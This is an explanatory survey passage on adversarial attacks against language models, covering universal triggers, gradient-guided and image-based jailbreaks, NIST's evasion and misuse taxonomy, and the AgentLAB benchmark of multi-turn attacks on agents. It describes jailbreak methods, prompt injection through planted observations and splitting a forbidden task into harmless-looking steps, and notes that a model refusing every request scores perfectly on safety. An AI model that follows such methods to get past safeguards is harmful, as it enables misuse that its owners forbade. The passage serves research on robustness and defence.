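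For reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues wrote triggers that contained a false answer and placed them before the paragraph. AddAny had searched for ten misleading words for each question separately, whereas each of these triggers was about as long but had to work for every question of one type. BiDAF gave exactly the planted answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, 46.7% of "where" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, these rates rose to 100%, 100% and 96.0%. BiDAF was evidently overstable here too, choosing an answer of the right type with little regard to the rest of the question.

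Their last target was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that continues a text. No single continuation is correct, so they searched for a trigger that would make racist text likely. Of 100 sampled outputs, 63 were explicitly racist, as were 58% when the same trigger was used on a larger version of the model. The results were similar when they left the user's text out of the search. This attack was already close to the definition of a jailbreak, because it had no original input to preserve and no correct output to compare with. But GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse anything, so there were no safeguards to get around.

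Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers later adapted the gradient-guided search from HotFlip and universal triggers to find text that makes chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. They add that text found using models with public parameters can also work on closed ones.

The early triggers were easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that looked natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim because simple heuristics can detect ungrammatical ones. For a jailbreak, looking natural matters only if a filter checks the prompt or someone other than the attacker reads it.

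### Robust models or weak attacks

Carlini and colleagues asked whether chatbots that behave well with ordinary users still behave well when an attacker searches for the worst possible input. They cite Jia and Liang, HotFlip, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and universal triggers as earlier work on the same problem.

They began with the best text attacks available in early 2023. The stronger one, ARCA, generalises the methods behind HotFlip and universal triggers. When it could choose 30 tokens, it got GPT-2 to produce toxic text in 84% of cases and LLaMA, a newer model that wasn't trained to avoid such output, in 61%. It succeeded in only 8% of cases against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that did have that training.

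Either Vicuna was robust, or the attack was too weak to find inputs that existed. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests that each had a known solution. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million short token sequences, picked an output that almost never occurred, and tested whether the attack could find any sequence of the same length that produced it. The outputs were harmless, since only the difficulty of the search mattered. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tests, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Brute force solved all of them because the researchers had used it to build the tests.

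These results show that a failed attack was poor evidence of safety, but the tests covered only GPT-2, so they do not show that Vicuna was unsafe.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. Pixels are nearly continuous, so projected gradient descent works on them, and it produced the chosen toxic output every time on all four models. The attack started from random noise and had no meaningful limit on the perturbation. The researchers reported its average L2 size, from 0.86 to 3.91, only to show how easy the attack was, and they saw no inherent reason to keep it small.

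A language model that accepts images converts a picture into embeddings and processes them together with the embeddings of words. Some embeddings lead to harmful output, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find real text with the same effect. The existence of such embeddings does not guarantee that such text exists, because an embedding may not correspond to any text, as Miyato and colleagues had found with their perturbations. The conjecture still turned out to be right, given the attacks on chat models that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

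### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later became much more pessimistic about the field. With Rando and Zhang, they argued in 2025 that language models had made adversarial problems harder in three ways.

Language-model jailbreaks are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers because harm has no formal definition and attackers have no agreed limits. The attacker may even retrain the model. Retraining an image classifier would be pointless as an attack, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong. But someone who wants forbidden information from a language model doesn't mind damaging its other abilities.

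Jailbreaks are harder to solve than attacks on image classifiers because neither attackers nor defenders have a good objective. An attacker on an image classifier can raise the loss directly. No loss function measures harm, so automated jailbreaks change discrete tokens to raise a proxy, such as the probability of a compliant reply. People still found stronger attacks by hand than the automated methods did. Defenders can't easily prove anything about an unbounded set of inputs. Robustness proofs for text classifiers needed a fixed list of substitutes for every word, and jailbreak defences have no comparable guarantee.

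Handmade attacks were common outside research long before chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the detector was unsure about. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. With language models, handmade attacks also became the strongest ones in research.

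Evaluation is harder partly because a defence can score well for the wrong reason. If its filter resembles the judge that scores the attacks, it blocks the replies the judge would have counted as harmful and may miss other harmful ones. A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect safety score, even though it is useless. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

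Rando and colleagues present several objections to their own case. One is that the old problems were simpler only because they were artificial, since nobody believed that real attackers had to stay inside a norm ball, and that researchers have now moved on to attacks that matter. Another is that refusing may be easier than classifying, because a classifier has to label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless questions, so a rule that checks each reply separately can miss the harm, much as a limit on each frame can miss the damage to an agent over an episode.

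Newer models are often harder to jailbreak. Rando and colleagues agree that this is true for typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the worst attacks, which matter more as models become more capable.

The best argument for exact budgets is that they made progress and failure measurable. For example, the scores of adversarially trained networks showed that small photographs were a much harder problem than handwritten digits. Rando and colleagues want researchers to pose more problems of this kind for language models, and suggest limiting a jailbreak to a fixed-length prefix or to bounded changes to a sentence.

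Such a limit would define what the attacker may do but not what counts as harm. The tests with GPT-2 defined both by fixing the number of tokens and the required output, which made it possible to judge ARCA clearly. However, success on these tests is weak evidence about dangerous output. The norm had the same weakness, as the certified digit classifier showed, but it was still useful for comparing methods.

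### Evasion and misuse in NIST's taxonomy

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues separates predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, from generative AI, which produces content. It places adversarial examples under evasion, an attack on a trained predictive model, and classifies evasion as an integrity violation, meaning that the system fails at its intended task.

Generative systems can suffer integrity violations too, but they also have a category of attack specific to them, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use. Jailbreaks belong in this category. The model may do the task very well, but its owner didn't want it to do that task for anyone.

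The taxonomy also separates direct prompting, in which the attacker is the system's main user, from indirect prompt injection.

Whether an attack counts as evasion or misuse depends more on what the model is used for than on how it is designed. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can do predictive work such as sentiment analysis. A spammer who gets a message past a language model that sorts e-mails has evaded a classifier, while one who gets the same model to write a forbidden e-mail has misused it.

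One of their examples does not fit this distinction. They discuss an attack that disguises a forbidden word from a chatbot in the section on evasion, next to Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, because the plain and disguised prompts mean the same and should have received the same treatment. By that reasoning, some jailbreaks are cases of oversensitivity, in which changing a prompt's form but not its meaning turns a refusal into an answer. This applies only when the model refuses the plain version, so it requires an original input, which the general definition of a jailbreak does not. NIST's summary page also lists evasion among the attacks on generative AI, though the introduction to the 2025 taxonomy does not.

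### Long attacks on language-model agents

Besides replying, a language-model agent can search an inbox, buy a product or run a program, and use the result to decide what to do next. *AgentLAB* covers 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated settings. At each step, the user gives an instruction, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent replies. A malicious user replaces some of the instructions, while an outside attacker replaces some of the observations. The attack succeeds if the agent's actions together complete the malicious task.

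The set-up in *AgentLAB* resembles the enchanting attack of 2017, which altered an Atari agent's frames to lead it to a chosen state. In both, the attacker plans a series of actions, watches what the agent does and adjusts. But *AgentLAB* does not draw on the 2017 attacks on reinforcement learning. It cites none of them, and its references lead back to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The Atari attacker had to keep each change to a frame small. In *AgentLAB*, the attacker can plant any text but has a limited number of turns, from 5 to 20 depending on the type of attack. The agent also acts on the meaning of the planted text, whereas the noise in an Atari frame meant nothing to a person. A person might also follow a convincing but false error message, and the benchmark doesn't require that a person would resist the attack. Some of the successful attacks may therefore be closer to fraud than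 to adversarial examples in the original sense.

Jiang and colleagues compared a single planted message with a series of up to five messages that the attacker adapted along the way. The table shows how often the agent carried out both the attacker's task and the user's.

| Model behind the agent | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
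| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 looked almost safe when the attacker had one attempt, but much less safe over several turns. The single attempt used a fixed message, while the multi-turn attacker could adapt to the agent, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of adapting. In separate tests, the attacker's success rose more steeply with extra turns than with extra rounds of rewriting. Newer models have since replaced all four models, so the figures describe early 2026 at best.

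Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every planted task, but a malicious user could still get it to complete 73.3% of another set of tasks by asking for a series of actions that each looked harmless. Adding safety reminders to its instructions lowered this rate only to 57.9%. When users instead tried to persuade it to do the whole malicious task, the same reminders lowered their success rate from 27.2% to 6.9%.
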